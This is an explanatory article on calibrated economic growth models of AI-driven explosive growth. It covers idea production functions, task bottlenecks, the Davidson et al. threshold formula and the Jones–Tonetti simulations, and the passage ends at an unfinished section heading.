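# How likely is explosive growth in calibrated models of AI and the economy?

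## What the models assume and what they count as an explosion

Explosive growth is growth whose rate keeps rising. In the richest countries, by contrast, output per person has grown at a roughly constant rate of about 2% a year since 1900. Economists and AI researchers have asked whether artificial intelligence could make growth explosive by taking over research and production. Many of them use growth models, which are small sets of equations that link output to workers, machines and technology and trace how these change over time. Calibrating a model means choosing its numbers to agree with data.

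The reason to expect unusual growth is a feedback loop. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes an older version of this loop. For most of history, better ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. As a result, world output accelerated. Its growth rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. The loop stopped around 1880 because people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. AI could restart it, since higher output can pay for more AI systems, which can then produce more ideas.

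Some models cover this loop across the whole economy. Others cover a narrower loop inside AI companies, where AI does the research that improves AI software. If that loop alone keeps accelerating progress, without growth in the stock of chips, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

### The idea production function

Most of these models share an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, the idea production function. In the notation of Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, it reads:

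dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, R is research effort, and dA/dt is the speed at which technology improves. The constant δ only sets the scale.

The exponent λ measures how much progress increases when more researchers work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if λ = 0.5, because researchers duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

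The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ R^λ / A^β. When β is positive, every advance lowers the growth rate that a given research effort can sustain. At β = 1, doubling technology halves that rate. The usual explanation is that researchers find the easiest ideas first. Tadepalli gives the example of AI developers improving their models by removing duplicated text from the training data, a discovery that can be made only once.

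The exponents λ and β combine into one number, r = λ/β, the returns to research. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, takes this name from Bloom and colleagues (2020). If research effort and technology both grow at steady rates, technology's growth rate, δ R^λ / A^β, is constant, so R^λ and A^β must grow equally fast. Then λ times the growth rate of research equals β times the growth rate of technology, which means technology grows r times as fast as research effort. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, technology doubles r times, so it quadruples at r = 2 and rises by 41% at r = 0.5.

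Researchers can estimate r more easily than λ and β separately. Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that Bloom and colleagues could estimate the ratio but could not tell whether both exponents are low or both are high. The philosopher Toby Ord uses r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which has the same threshold of 1.

### The simplest loop

When people do the research, R depends on the number of researchers, and better technology does not by itself raise it. If that number is fixed and β is above zero, growth slows down. If AI does all the research, however, R is proportional to A, the efficiency of AI software, because doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. With suitable units, R = A. If λ = 1 as well, the growth rate of technology is δ A^(1−β). Each doubling of A multiplies this rate by 2^(1−β), so each doubling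 takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the one before.

| r | β | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings, in units of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.87 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.19 | 24.6 |

At r = 1.25, each doubling of technology takes less time than the one before, and the total time for infinitely many doublings is only about 7.7 times the length of the first. If the first takes a year, technology reaches infinity before the end of the eighth year. At r = 0.8, the number of AI researchers still grows, but the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster, so progress slows. At the threshold, r = 1, growth is steady.

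For other values of λ, the factor is 2^(β−λ). Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) put estimates from three fields of AI research into this formula in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* and find that each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last.

Whether progress accelerates depends only on r, but how fast it accelerates also depends on β. In the compact form that *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) uses, the growth rate is proportional to A^(β(r−1)). Halving both exponents in the first row of the table, to λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, leaves r at 1.25 but raises the 7.7 to about 15.

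Setting R = A is also a stronger assumption than it seems. It is natural if A measures how efficiently a given AI runs. But if better software makes AI systems more capable, R depends on how many extra researchers a more capable system is worth. Chan and colleagues assume proportionality in that case too, and call the assumption potentially questionable.

### Bottlenecks

Unlike the simple loop, task-based models include tasks that AI cannot do. They divide research, or the production of goods, into many tasks. AI performs a fraction f of them, called the automation share, and people perform the rest. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far abundance in one task makes up for scarcity in another. At σ = 0 it does not help at all, just as extra sugar cannot replace missing flour in a recipe. As σ rises toward 1, the scarce task limits total output less, and above 1, total output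 can grow without limit on the abundant tasks alone. Some papers use ρ instead, where σ = 1/(1−ρ), so ρ = −1 means σ = 0.5.

When σ = 0.5, total research output is the harmonic mean of the output on the separate tasks, which is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. Suppose a laboratory's staff supply one unit of work on every task, for a total output of 1. AI then takes over half of the tasks, and the staff move to the other half, where they supply two units each. If AI supplies ten units on each of its tasks, the average of 1/10 and 1/2 is 0.3, so total output is about 3.3. If AI supplies a million units on each, total output is still just under 4.

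In Tadepalli's general formula, research output can rise by at most a factor of (1−f)^(−1/(1−σ)), where f is the share of tasks automated and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. This ceiling is very sensitive to both parameters. If σ is 0.5, raising the automated share from half to 90% lifts the ceiling from 4 to 100. If half of tasks are automated, raising σ from 0.5 to 0.8 lifts it from 4 to 32.

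The central result of Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, is that when σ is below 1, any fixed ceiling on the share of tasks that can be automated rules out a lasting explosion, because scarce human labor eventually limits growth. Only complete automation removes that limit. They connect this to Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of slowly improving sectors to take up a growing share of the economy. At σ = 1, growth can explode if a large enough share of tasks is automated. Above 1, machines can replace researchers so freely that growth explodes under fairly general conditions even without further automation, which is one reason they treat σ below 1 as the natural case.

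In their model, when σ is below 1, an explosion requires complete automation, but complete automation does not guarantee one. Ideas may run out too fast for AI researchers as well. Physical limits may also prevent some essential task from improving. Their example is the power plant, whose efficiency thermodynamics limits however well it is designed.

The result concerns an automation share that stops short of 1. If the share keeps climbing toward 1, the ceiling keeps rising. Aghion and colleagues show that automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year can sustain steady exponential growth. Tadepalli's model permits an explosion even if people always perform some tasks, provided that the share of such tasks shrinks fast enough. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a similar conclusion for a model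 with several research sectors.

Bottlenecks can also lie in inputs other than human labor. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu apply the same logic to research labor and the computing power used in experiments. They find that if the stock of chips is fixed and σ between these two inputs is below 1, a software intelligence explosion requires a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. In that case, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI. They consider this fairly implausible. Because σ can describe substitution between tasks in one study and between inputs in another, an estimate of one may not apply to the other.

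### Four events under one name

In the strictest sense, an explosion is a finite-time singularity, in which technology or output reaches infinity at a definite date. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type II explosion. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anybody in the field expects this to happen literally, and treats the singularity as a sign that the equation must fail at some earlier point. The equation may still describe a long stretch of progress before then. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that r must eventually drop below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. The date of a singularity is also a poor forecast. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* recounts that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of population data, and their singularity fell on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth began to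 slow decades before that date.

Sustained acceleration is a weaker condition than a singularity. The growth rate keeps rising but is finite at every date, which Aghion and colleagues call Type I. Tadepalli defines a software intelligence explosion as sustained acceleration with chips and human researchers fixed, so a temporary burst does not count. In the simple loop, any r above 1 produces a singularity, so sustained acceleration never occurs without one. Ord shows that this is specific to equations that raise A to a power. If dA/dt equals A log A, A outgrows every exponential but is still finite at every date. Ord also proves that if the loop runs in separate rounds, each with a new generation of AI, a singularity can occur only if the length of a round shrinks toward zero.

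A third group of studies defines explosive growth as growth above a fixed rate. Davidson's threshold is growth in gross world product of more than 30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. At 30%, the world economy would double every 2.6 years. This definition and the previous one can give different results. An economy that settles at a constant 35% counts as explosive here even though its growth has stopped accelerating, while one whose growth rises from 2% to 6% over a century does not count, even though its growth is accelerating.

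Finally, some authors count compressed progress as an explosion, meaning that several years of AI advances at the earlier pace happen within a single year. Chan and colleagues speak of years of advances within months or less. This can happen even when r is below 1. Suppose that full automation raises research effort tenfold overnight, with λ = 1 and r = 0.8. Progress becomes ten times as fast and then starts to slow, but the first four doublings together take about half the time that a single doubling would otherwise have taken. Authors who count compressed progress could call this an explosion, while those who look for sustained acceleration would not.

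A singularity in AI software would not necessarily cause one in world output. Aghion and colleagues note that if physical tasks are essential to production, a runaway superintelligence might have only modest direct effects on the output of goods, and any larger effect would have to come through its inventions.

### Where the percentages come from

A point calibration uses one best estimate for each parameter and returns one outcome. With β = 0.8, for example, the simple loop produces an explosion. This method is transparent, but it doesn't show how sensitive the outcome is to the estimates.

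A sensitivity test changes a model's inputs and measures how the result changes. In the simple loop, it would show that the explosion disappears once β passes 1, but not how plausible a β above 1 is. More elaborate versions estimate how much of the uncertainty about the outcome researchers would remove by learning one parameter exactly, which helps them decide what to measure next.

A Monte Carlo simulation assigns each uncertain parameter a probability distribution, then runs the model thousands of times, each time with new values drawn from those distributions. The result is the share of draws in which the event occurs. This can suggest a different conclusion from a point calibration of the same model. For example, Tadepalli's best estimates produce an explosion, but slightly fewer than half of the draws do.

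Such a share depends on choices that the data may not settle. Suppose we know only that r lies between 0.5 and 2. If every value in that range is equally likely, r exceeds 1 in 67% of draws. If equal proportional ranges are equally likely, so that r is as likely to fall between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2, the share is 50%. The share also depends on the model's assumptions, such as that full automation has already happened, or that no shortage of chips for experiments slows progress. Tadepalli says explicitly that the reported share is not the probability of an explosion.

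To turn the share of simulation runs that explode into a probability of an explosion, a forecaster has to judge how likely the model is to be right and how likely an explosion is if it is wrong. For example, if 50% of runs explode, a forecaster who gives the model and its distributions a 60% chance of being about right, and an explosion a 10% chance if they are wrong, would arrive at 34%.

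## Formulas for how much automation would tip growth into an explosion

In the simple loop, AI does all the research on AI software, and the rest of the economy plays no part. Partial automation is likely to come first, and in many places at once. AI might do most of the work in software research, a fifth in chip design and a tenth in offices, with progress in each area helping the others. Davidson and colleagues derive a formula for when such partial automation produces explosive growth, which in their formula means a finite-time singularity. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued their paper in May 2026. A January draft, *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), contained the formula and most of the calibration.

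### How the sectors feed one another

The model divides the economy into four sectors. Software research improves AI algorithms. Chip research increases the computing power that a dollar buys. General research covers all other technology and raises productivity in the fourth sector, the production of goods and services. A fixed fraction of output goes into buying chips.

The supply of AI labor, measured in human-equivalent workers, is the efficiency of software multiplied by the stock of computing power, so doubling either one doubles AI labor. In every sector AI performs a fraction f of the tasks and people perform the rest. The two combine as follows:

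effective labor ∝ (AI labor)^f × (human labor)^(1−f)

This form, called Cobb-Douglas, corresponds to σ = 1. If AI does 20% of the tasks, doubling AI labor raises effective labor by 15%, however much AI labor there already is. In the three research sectors, effective labor enters an idea production function, and each sector has its own r.

Some of the resulting loops are purely technological. Better chips help researchers write better algorithms, which in turn help design chips. The January draft gives the example of AlphaChip, a Google DeepMind system that lays out chip components. Google has reportedly used it on every generation of its own AI chips since 2020.

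Other loops run through the economy. Higher output pays for more chips, which supply more AI labor, which raises output again. Human labor does not grow this way today, because richer countries do not have more children. When AI takes over a task from people, the labor available for that task can therefore grow with the economy. Automation can thus offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, even if AI is no better at research than the people it replaces.

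### The condition, term by term

Growth explodes in the model if

f_Y + f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_A r_A/(1−α) > 1

The subscripts stand for output (Y), software (S), chip hardware (H) and general research (A). Capital's share of income is α, so labor's share is 1−α. To see where the terms come from, suppose that AI labor rises by 1% and stays there. Each term gives the further percentage rise in AI labor that eventually follows through one sector:

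- In software, research effort rises by f_S percent. Software efficiency eventually rises r_S times as much, and AI labor rises in proportion.
- In chip research, the same steps raise the computing power that a dollar buys by f_H r_H percent.
- In production, effective labor rises by f_Y percent. Output rises by less at first, because the stock of machines and buildings is still the same. Once investment has increased that stock in step with output, output is f_Y percent higher, and so is spending on chips.
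- In general research, productivity eventually rises by f_A r_A percent. Investment again adds to the gain, by a factor of 1/(1−α), which is 1.67 if labor earns 60% of income.

If the four terms add up to more than 1, each round of feedback is larger than the one before. If they add up to less than 1, the rounds shrink. When AI does all of software research and nothing else, the condition reduces to r_S > 1, the threshold of the simple loop.

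Another special case has a longer history. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, treats an economy with one technology, in which capital performs some of the tasks in production and some of the tasks in research. Capital helps produce ideas, ideas raise output, and output pays for more capital. If output rises in proportion to technology, growth explodes when

m / [β (1−k)] > 1

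where k is the share of production tasks that capital performs, m is its share of research tasks, and β describes how much harder ideas become to find. With k, m and β all at one half, the left side is 2 and growth explodes.

Aghion, Jones and Jones published this result in 2019 with an error in the proof. The economist Phil Trammell noticed the error and supplied a correct proof, and in December 2025 Jones obtained a shorter one from the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. The shorter proof rescales capital and technology so that, apart from depreciation, how fast each changes depends only on the level of the other. Technology therefore eventually improves at least as fast as a constant times some power of its own level. The exponent is above 1 exactly when the condition holds, and technology then reaches infinity at a finite date. Depreciation cannot prevent this, because it grows only in proportion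 to capital while the feedback grows faster.

Removing the software and chip terms from the four-sector formula gives Jones's condition in another form and shows how much the two AI sectors contribute. The January draft uses economy-wide figures in a one-technology model, with capital's share in research at 0.1, β at 3.4 and labor's share of income at 0.6. The feedback strength is then 0.1/(3.4 × 0.6), or about 0.05, a twentieth of the level required for an explosion.

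### The thresholds

Davidson and colleagues take r_H = 5 and r_A = 0.32 from studies of past research, set r_S at about 1, and put labor's share of income at 0.6. The condition becomes

f_Y + f_S + 5 f_H + 0.53 f_A > 1

If AI performs the same fraction of tasks in all four sectors, the threshold for explosive growth is 1/7.53, or 13%. The threshold is 17% if AI performs tasks only in software and chip research, 20% if only in chip research, and about 100% if only in software research.

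The low figures come mainly from chips. A value of 5 for r_H means that each time cumulative research effort on chips doubled, computing power per dollar doubled five times, a 32-fold increase. For general research, the same doubling of effort raised productivity by only about 25%. Automating 1% of chip research tasks therefore moves the economy as far toward an explosion as automating 5% of the tasks in all production of goods and services. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, puts that ratio at about ten, but the formula gives five. The ratio is close to ten only when chip research is compared with general research.

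A small industry can matter more than the rest of the economy because the condition for explosive growth concerns long-run growth rates, which a sector's size does not affect. Steady improvement in chips raises the growth of AI labor by the same amount whether chip research employs ten thousand people or a million. Size does affect how long the economy takes to reach its long-run path.

Growth becomes more sensitive to automation near the threshold. If the terms add up to G, the loops multiply any outside push to the growth of AI labor, such as a growing population, by 1/(1−G). With equal automation in all sectors, this multiplier is 1.4 when AI does 4% of tasks, 2.5 at 8% and about 10 at 12%. Davidson and colleagues calculate that 8% automation would double the long-run growth rate of output, while 13% would make growth explosive. An economy in this model could therefore show moderate effects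 for a while and then need only a little more automation for growth to explode. When AI works only in software and production, and not in chip research, the gap is much wider, with growth doubling at 16% automation and exploding at 50%.

### How the thresholds move with the returns to research

Because the condition is a simple sum, other values are easy to test. The second column of the table contains the published thresholds, and the remaining columns change one value at a time.

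| Where AI performs tasks (equal shares) | r_S = 1, r_H = 5 | r_H = 1 | r_S = 0.83 | r_S = 1.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | about 100% | about 100% | never | 79% |
| Chip research | 20% | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Software and chip research | 17% | 50% | 17% | 16% |
| Software research and production | 50% | 50% | 55% | 44% |
| All four sectors | 13% | 28% | 14% | 13% |

The economy-wide threshold depends heavily on r_H and hardly at all on r_S. If chip research had the same returns as software research, the threshold would rise from 13% to 28%. If chip research had no returns, it would be about 39%. The estimate of r_H = 5 reflects half a century of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, so using it assumes that AI researchers will find improvements as plentiful as their human predecessors did. Davidson and colleagues warn that transistors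 as small as 2 nanometers may be close to the physical limit, which is a reason to expect lower returns in future.

For software research alone, the threshold depends on r_S. If r_S is 0.83, even complete automation would not cause an explosion, but if it is 1.26, automating 79% of the tasks would be enough. Both values are within the January draft's range of 0.83 to 1.3, and that range comes from research on chess engines and computer vision rather than on frontier AI. The calibration therefore cannot settle whether a software intelligence explosion is possible.

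A low r_S matters much less once other sectors contribute. With r_S = 0.83 and software research fully automated, the sum is 0.17 short of the threshold. Automating 2.6% of the tasks in each of the other three sectors closes that gap. If r_H = 1, the required share is 6.7%.

The weight on production, by contrast, does not depend on research. If AI performed every task in production, the sum would be exactly 1 even without technological progress, because machines could keep building more machines. Any contribution from research would then tip the economy into an explosion. In this model, complete automation everywhere therefore leads to a singularity for any positive returns to research. This result depends on the assumption that nothing else is scarce. Davidson and colleagues also try a version in which an input in fixed supply, such as land, accounts for 10% of production. Full automation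 of production then no longer brings the sum to 1 by itself, but the economy-wide threshold rises only from 13% to 14%, because chip and software research keep their full weight.

The estimate for general research has a different weakness. It measures productivity growth in the whole economy, which already includes gains from better chips and software, so the model counts some progress twice. This makes little difference to the result, because even with no automation in general research, the threshold for the other three sectors is still only 14%.

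### From a threshold to a date

An economy just past the threshold could take a very long time to reach a singularity. In the simple loop with λ = 1, technology reaches infinity after about 146 times the length of its first doubling if r = 1.01, and after 7.7 times if r = 1.25. Davidson and colleagues say in their column that an economy close to the threshold may take many decades.

Davidson and colleagues get a much earlier date from a simulation that they calibrate to trends in AI progress. They assume that AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and the simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years. In the formula, software contributes 1.00, which is enough on its own to reach the threshold. Chips add 0.25, production 0.05 and general research 0.03, for a total of 1.33.

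With r_S = 0.83 the total falls to 1.16, and with r_H = 1 it falls to 1.13. Each change is plausible, and either one alone still allows an explosion, presumably at a later date. Together they lower the total to 0.96, which prevents the singularity that the original values produce within six years.

Such an early date also depends on investment. In the January draft, Davidson and colleagues note that the cost of building a frontier AI model had grown about tenfold every two years for six years, and that at this pace a single model in 2028 would cost more than 1% of US output. They think this growth is unlikely to continue unless AI raises output enough to pay for it. That is possible in the economic model, but output would have to rise early enough to sustain the growth in investment.

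The six-year figure comes from a single set of parameter values, so there is no share of draws to report with it. Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, quotes Korinek, one of the four economists, as saying that full automation of AI research may lead to a singularity "within as little as three years". Both periods start when AI takes over the research completely, so neither is a forecast of a calendar date.

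Some features of the model favor early dates. It counts only the chips that run AI workers, leaving out the computing power that researchers need for training and experiments. It also assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible for very large numbers of researchers, because some steps in research have to follow others.

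The threshold is also not a prediction for the next few years. In the extreme scenario of Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and growth reaches 15% a year. That share is far above the 13% threshold, but growth is still finite. However, the scenario comes from a different model, which stops in 2030.

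### What happens if human tasks become bottlenecks

All of these thresholds assume σ = 1. In that case, if AI does 13% of the tasks in a sector, multiplying AI labor by a thousand multiplies effective labor by about 2.5, multiplying it by a million gives a factor of 6, and there is no upper limit. At σ = 0.5, effective labor can't exceed 1.32 times what people produced on their own. A fixed share of 13% cannot sustain an explosion at any σ below 1, so it stops being a threshold if σ falls even slightly below 1.

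The loops weaken because each further 1% increase in AI labor adds less to effective labor than the one before. Suppose σ is 0.5, AI does 13% of the tasks, and every task initially receives the same amount of labor. A 1% increase in AI labor then raises effective labor by 0.13%. After AI labor has grown a hundredfold, another 1% increase raises effective labor by only 0.0015%. Every loop in the formula that still includes human tasks weakens by a similar proportion. In their column, Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening" and refer to work by the economists Jones and Tonetti.

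The January draft left out bottlenecks. In the May paper, Davidson and colleagues derive how fast AI must keep automating tasks to keep the feedback loops as strong. Growth still explodes if each 1% rise in AI labor relative to human labor shrinks the ratio of non-automated to automated tasks by at least (1−θ)%, where θ is their symbol for σ.

At σ = 1, the ratio of human to AI tasks does not have to fall, so a fixed share is enough. At σ = 0.5, the ratio has to fall by 0.5% for each 1% rise in AI labor, or by about 29% each time AI labor doubles relative to human labor. Starting from 13%, a thousandfold rise in AI labor then requires AI to perform 83% of tasks, and a millionfold rise requires 99.3%. At σ = 0.9, the shares are only 23% and 37%. The 13% threshold is therefore only a starting point, and the share AI eventually has to reach depends mostly on σ.

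According to trends that Davidson and colleagues cite, the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. Together these trends amount to roughly a tenfold increase each year. If AI labor grew at that rate while human labor stayed constant, it would rise a thousandfold in about three years. For any sector's feedback to keep its strength at σ = 0.5, AI would have to go from doing 13% of that sector's tasks to 83% within those three years. Because each doubling of AI labor takes less time than the last in an explosion, the yearly pace of automation would have to keep rising.

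Whether real automation could meet this condition is an empirical question that depends on σ and how fast AI takes over tasks. The May paper shows that bottlenecks do not rule out an explosion, but it does not show that one is likely. Davidson and colleagues themselves say that their result is about possibility.

By the same reasoning, an explosion in the six-year scenario again depends on r_S. Software research is fully automated in that scenario, so scarce human labor cannot weaken its feedback loop. The other sectors stay at 5% automation. With σ below 1, their contribution of 0.33 would shrink toward zero as AI labor grew, and software research would have to sustain the explosion alone. It could do so only if r_S were above 1, and the calibration puts it at about 1.

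Bottlenecks in chip research would hold back growth especially strongly, since its tasks carry five times the weight of tasks in software or production. For example, Davidson and colleagues suggest that AI may become excellent at designing and testing chips while people still have to carry out the physical experiments, at least until robots are good enough. If chip research contributed nothing, the other three sectors would need 39% automation even at σ = 1.

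Substitution between tasks is only part of the problem, because consumers can also shift their spending toward things that AI does not produce. The model cannot represent this shift because it has a single final good. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, list five assumptions that must all hold for double-digit growth to arrive soon. One is that spending stays high on what AI automates, which could fail if people want personal services or goods that depend on scarce materials. Others are that automation is fast throughout the economy and that firms have buyers for the extra output. Moll and Imas accept that standard growth theory permits an explosion, and they expect AI's capabilities to keep growing very quickly. But for the next 10 to 15 years, they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely and 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. They have bet that growth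 in US output per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

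## Simulations fitted to past economic growth

The threshold formula takes the automation share as given. To estimate when an economy might cross the threshold, a modeler also needs to know how quickly machines take over tasks, and past data are the obvious place to start. The most detailed attempt to use them is *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026). They measure how much automation has contributed to American growth since 1950, build a model around those measurements and use it to simulate future growth. They call the paper preliminary, and its numbers have changed between drafts. The figures below come from the March 2026 draft unless another date is given.

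### How much past growth came from automation

Production in the model requires a fixed range of tasks. Either a machine or a worker can do each task, and firms automate a task once machines have improved enough, relative to workers, to do it at lower cost. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, so the tasks that still depend on people are bottlenecks, which they call "weak links".

A simple calculation shows how strong this assumption is. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). Software makes up about 2% of GDP, so infinite software would raise output by less than 1%. If cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP, automating all of it perfectly would raise output by just under a fifth. The gain would be 50% if σ were 0.5, and output would more than triple if σ were 0.75.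 Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of a later essay by Jones, gives a gain of 19% from automating cognitive work that makes up half of all inputs, which matches σ = 0.2. At σ = 0.5, output would double.

These are one-time gains from a fixed set of tasks. For growth over time, Jones and Tonetti look at total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more workers and more machines cannot explain. Switching a task from a worker to a machine adds nothing to it at first, because firms switch at the point where the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, when the task starts to improve at the pace of machines. Productivity growth therefore has two parts:

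productivity growth = baseline + (capital's share of income) × (machines' lead)

The baseline includes people getting better at given tasks and any other source of productivity. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people.

In American private business, output per worker, adjusted for changes in labor's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year from 1950 to 2023. Automation contributes to that growth by concentrating workers on fewer tasks. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, this effect adds x/(1−σ) to annual growth. Jones and Tonetti put x at 1.7%, which gives a contribution of 2.4% and leaves a baseline of about −0.1% a year. Productivity grew by 1.2% a year, so essentially all of that growth has to come from the second term. Since capital earns 35% of income, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster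 than people.

The "at least" depends on the assumption that firms tend to automate tasks that use more labor than average. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as arithmetic, tend to be easy for machines.

They then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving but taken over no new tasks after 1950. Private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth. The tasks that machines already did in 1950 would have become so cheap that they made up almost none of the economy's costs, so improving them further would hardly have mattered.

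### Asking ChatGPT which tasks machines took over

No statistical agency records the share of tasks that machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti estimated it using Deep Research, a version of OpenAI's ChatGPT that searches for sources and writes reports. For each industry, Deep Research listed 100 or more essential tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do, such as assembling engines and fitting windshields in car manufacturing. It then estimated what percentage of each task machines performed at intervals of about a decade. An industry's automation share is the simple average of these percentages across its tasks.

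For private business as a whole, the share rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. People's share therefore fell from 67% to 19%, which gives the rate of 1.7% a year. In computer manufacturing, the rate was 4.2%.

Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement". In the January draft, they described the ChatGPT estimates as the main weakness in their results. The published instructions for the car industry still have ChatGPT estimate the fraction of farms that have automated each task, evidently a leftover from the agriculture version. Jones and Tonetti plan to add repeated runs and error margins in later drafts.

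The result is sensitive to the automation rate. When Jones and Tonetti halve that rate, machines in private business improve only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, down from 3.6, so the aggregate data no longer show a large gap. Changing σ has a smaller effect, with a gap of 2.2 points at σ = 0.1 and 6.2 at σ = 0.5.

### Two simulated futures

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function. Research uses the economy's ordinary output, so automating production automates research too. New ideas improve machines much more than people, and better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. The returns to research, r, are low at one third, in line with Bloom and colleagues. In the baseline, the share of tasks that people perform shrinks toward zero but never reaches it.

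The first simulation keeps the machines' lead at its historical value of 3.6 points. Growth in income per person rises from 2.0% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, income is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.

Even this mild acceleration depends partly on an assumption. The accounting leaves a drag on productivity of 0.6% a year that automation does not explain, and Jones and Tonetti assume it fades slowly to zero. Removing a drag of that size would by itself raise growth by about as much as the whole increase by 2075.

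In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their lead is 9.5 percentage points. Growth starts at 4.2% in 2020, passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

The second scenario is less extreme than it sounds. Productivity in the computer industry grew by 12.8% a year, but most of that growth came from sources other than automation. The simulation takes from the industry only how much faster machines improve than people, and assumes that people improve by 0.5% a year, as in the first scenario. It also starts in 2020 with growth at twice the usual US rate. Income becomes infinite after about 40 years, so if growth doubled in 2026 instead, that would happen in the mid-2060s.

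Jones and Tonetti also vary their assumption about the last few tasks. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes even in the historical scenario, though not in this century. If people always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. For about the first 75 years of the historical scenario, these paths are indistinguishable from the baseline, so observing growth in 2050 would help little in telling which path the economy was on.

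### How σ and the speed of automation move the date

In the baseline, growth explodes if Φ, a measure of feedback strength, is above 1. Φ plays the same role as the sum in the threshold formula. It is 0.95 in the historical scenario and 2.06 in the computer scenario.

If Φ is below 1, growth settles at Φn/(1−Φ), where n is population growth. With n at 1%, a Φ of 0.95 gives 19% a year. Growth in the historical scenario is therefore heading toward a rate far above any on record, but it rises so slowly that it is still far below that rate in 2075. At Φ = 0.97, growth would settle at 32%, which would count as explosive under Davidson's 30% definition even without a singularity.

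Jones and Tonetti do not publish explosion dates for other values of σ. They do give two approximations from which one can work out rough dates:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1−σ)) / 3%

years to infinite income ≈ 1 / ((Φ−1) × initial growth rate)

The table applies them to several values of σ. The last column keeps initial growth at 4.2%.

| σ | Φ if x = 1.7% (private business) | Φ if x = 4% (computer industry) | Rough years to infinite income if x = 4% |
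|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.65 | 37 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 1.83 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 2.07 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 2.83 | 13 |

The approximate years are useful only for comparison, since at σ = 0.3 the approximation gives 22 years and the full simulation gives about 40. By this rough measure, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.5 shortens the wait by almost two thirds.

The date is even more sensitive to the speed of automation. With σ at 0.3 and initial growth unchanged, doubling x from 4% to 8% shortens the wait from 22 years to 8, and halving x to 2% lengthens it to about 200 years.

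The historical scenario is almost exactly at the threshold. According to the approximation, Φ reaches 1 if σ is 0.32 instead of 0.30, or if x is 1.75% instead of 1.7%. Neither economists nor ChatGPT can measure these quantities that precisely, so the model can't be used to tell whether growth would eventually explode if past trends continued. If the true automation rate were half the estimate, Φ would be 0.57 and growth would settle at about 1.3% a year without accelerating.

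The January draft shows the same sensitivity. In it, Jones and Tonetti used σ = 0.5 and obtained Φ = 1.40, so growth exploded even on historical trends. A rough calculation put infinite income 178 years away. The March version produced steady growth instead, but the forecast for the next few decades hardly changed. Income in 2060 was 19% above trend in the January draft and 13% above trend in the March version.

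The fast scenario has changed more. May slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) show growth of 13.0% in 2040, up from 9.6% in the March version. Income per person in 2050 is 23.5 times what the old trend would give, up from 7.4 times, which implies an earlier explosion. By July, accounts of the paper gave σ as 0.2. A lower σ alone would delay an explosion, so other inputs must have changed too.

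### Is the computer industry fast enough?

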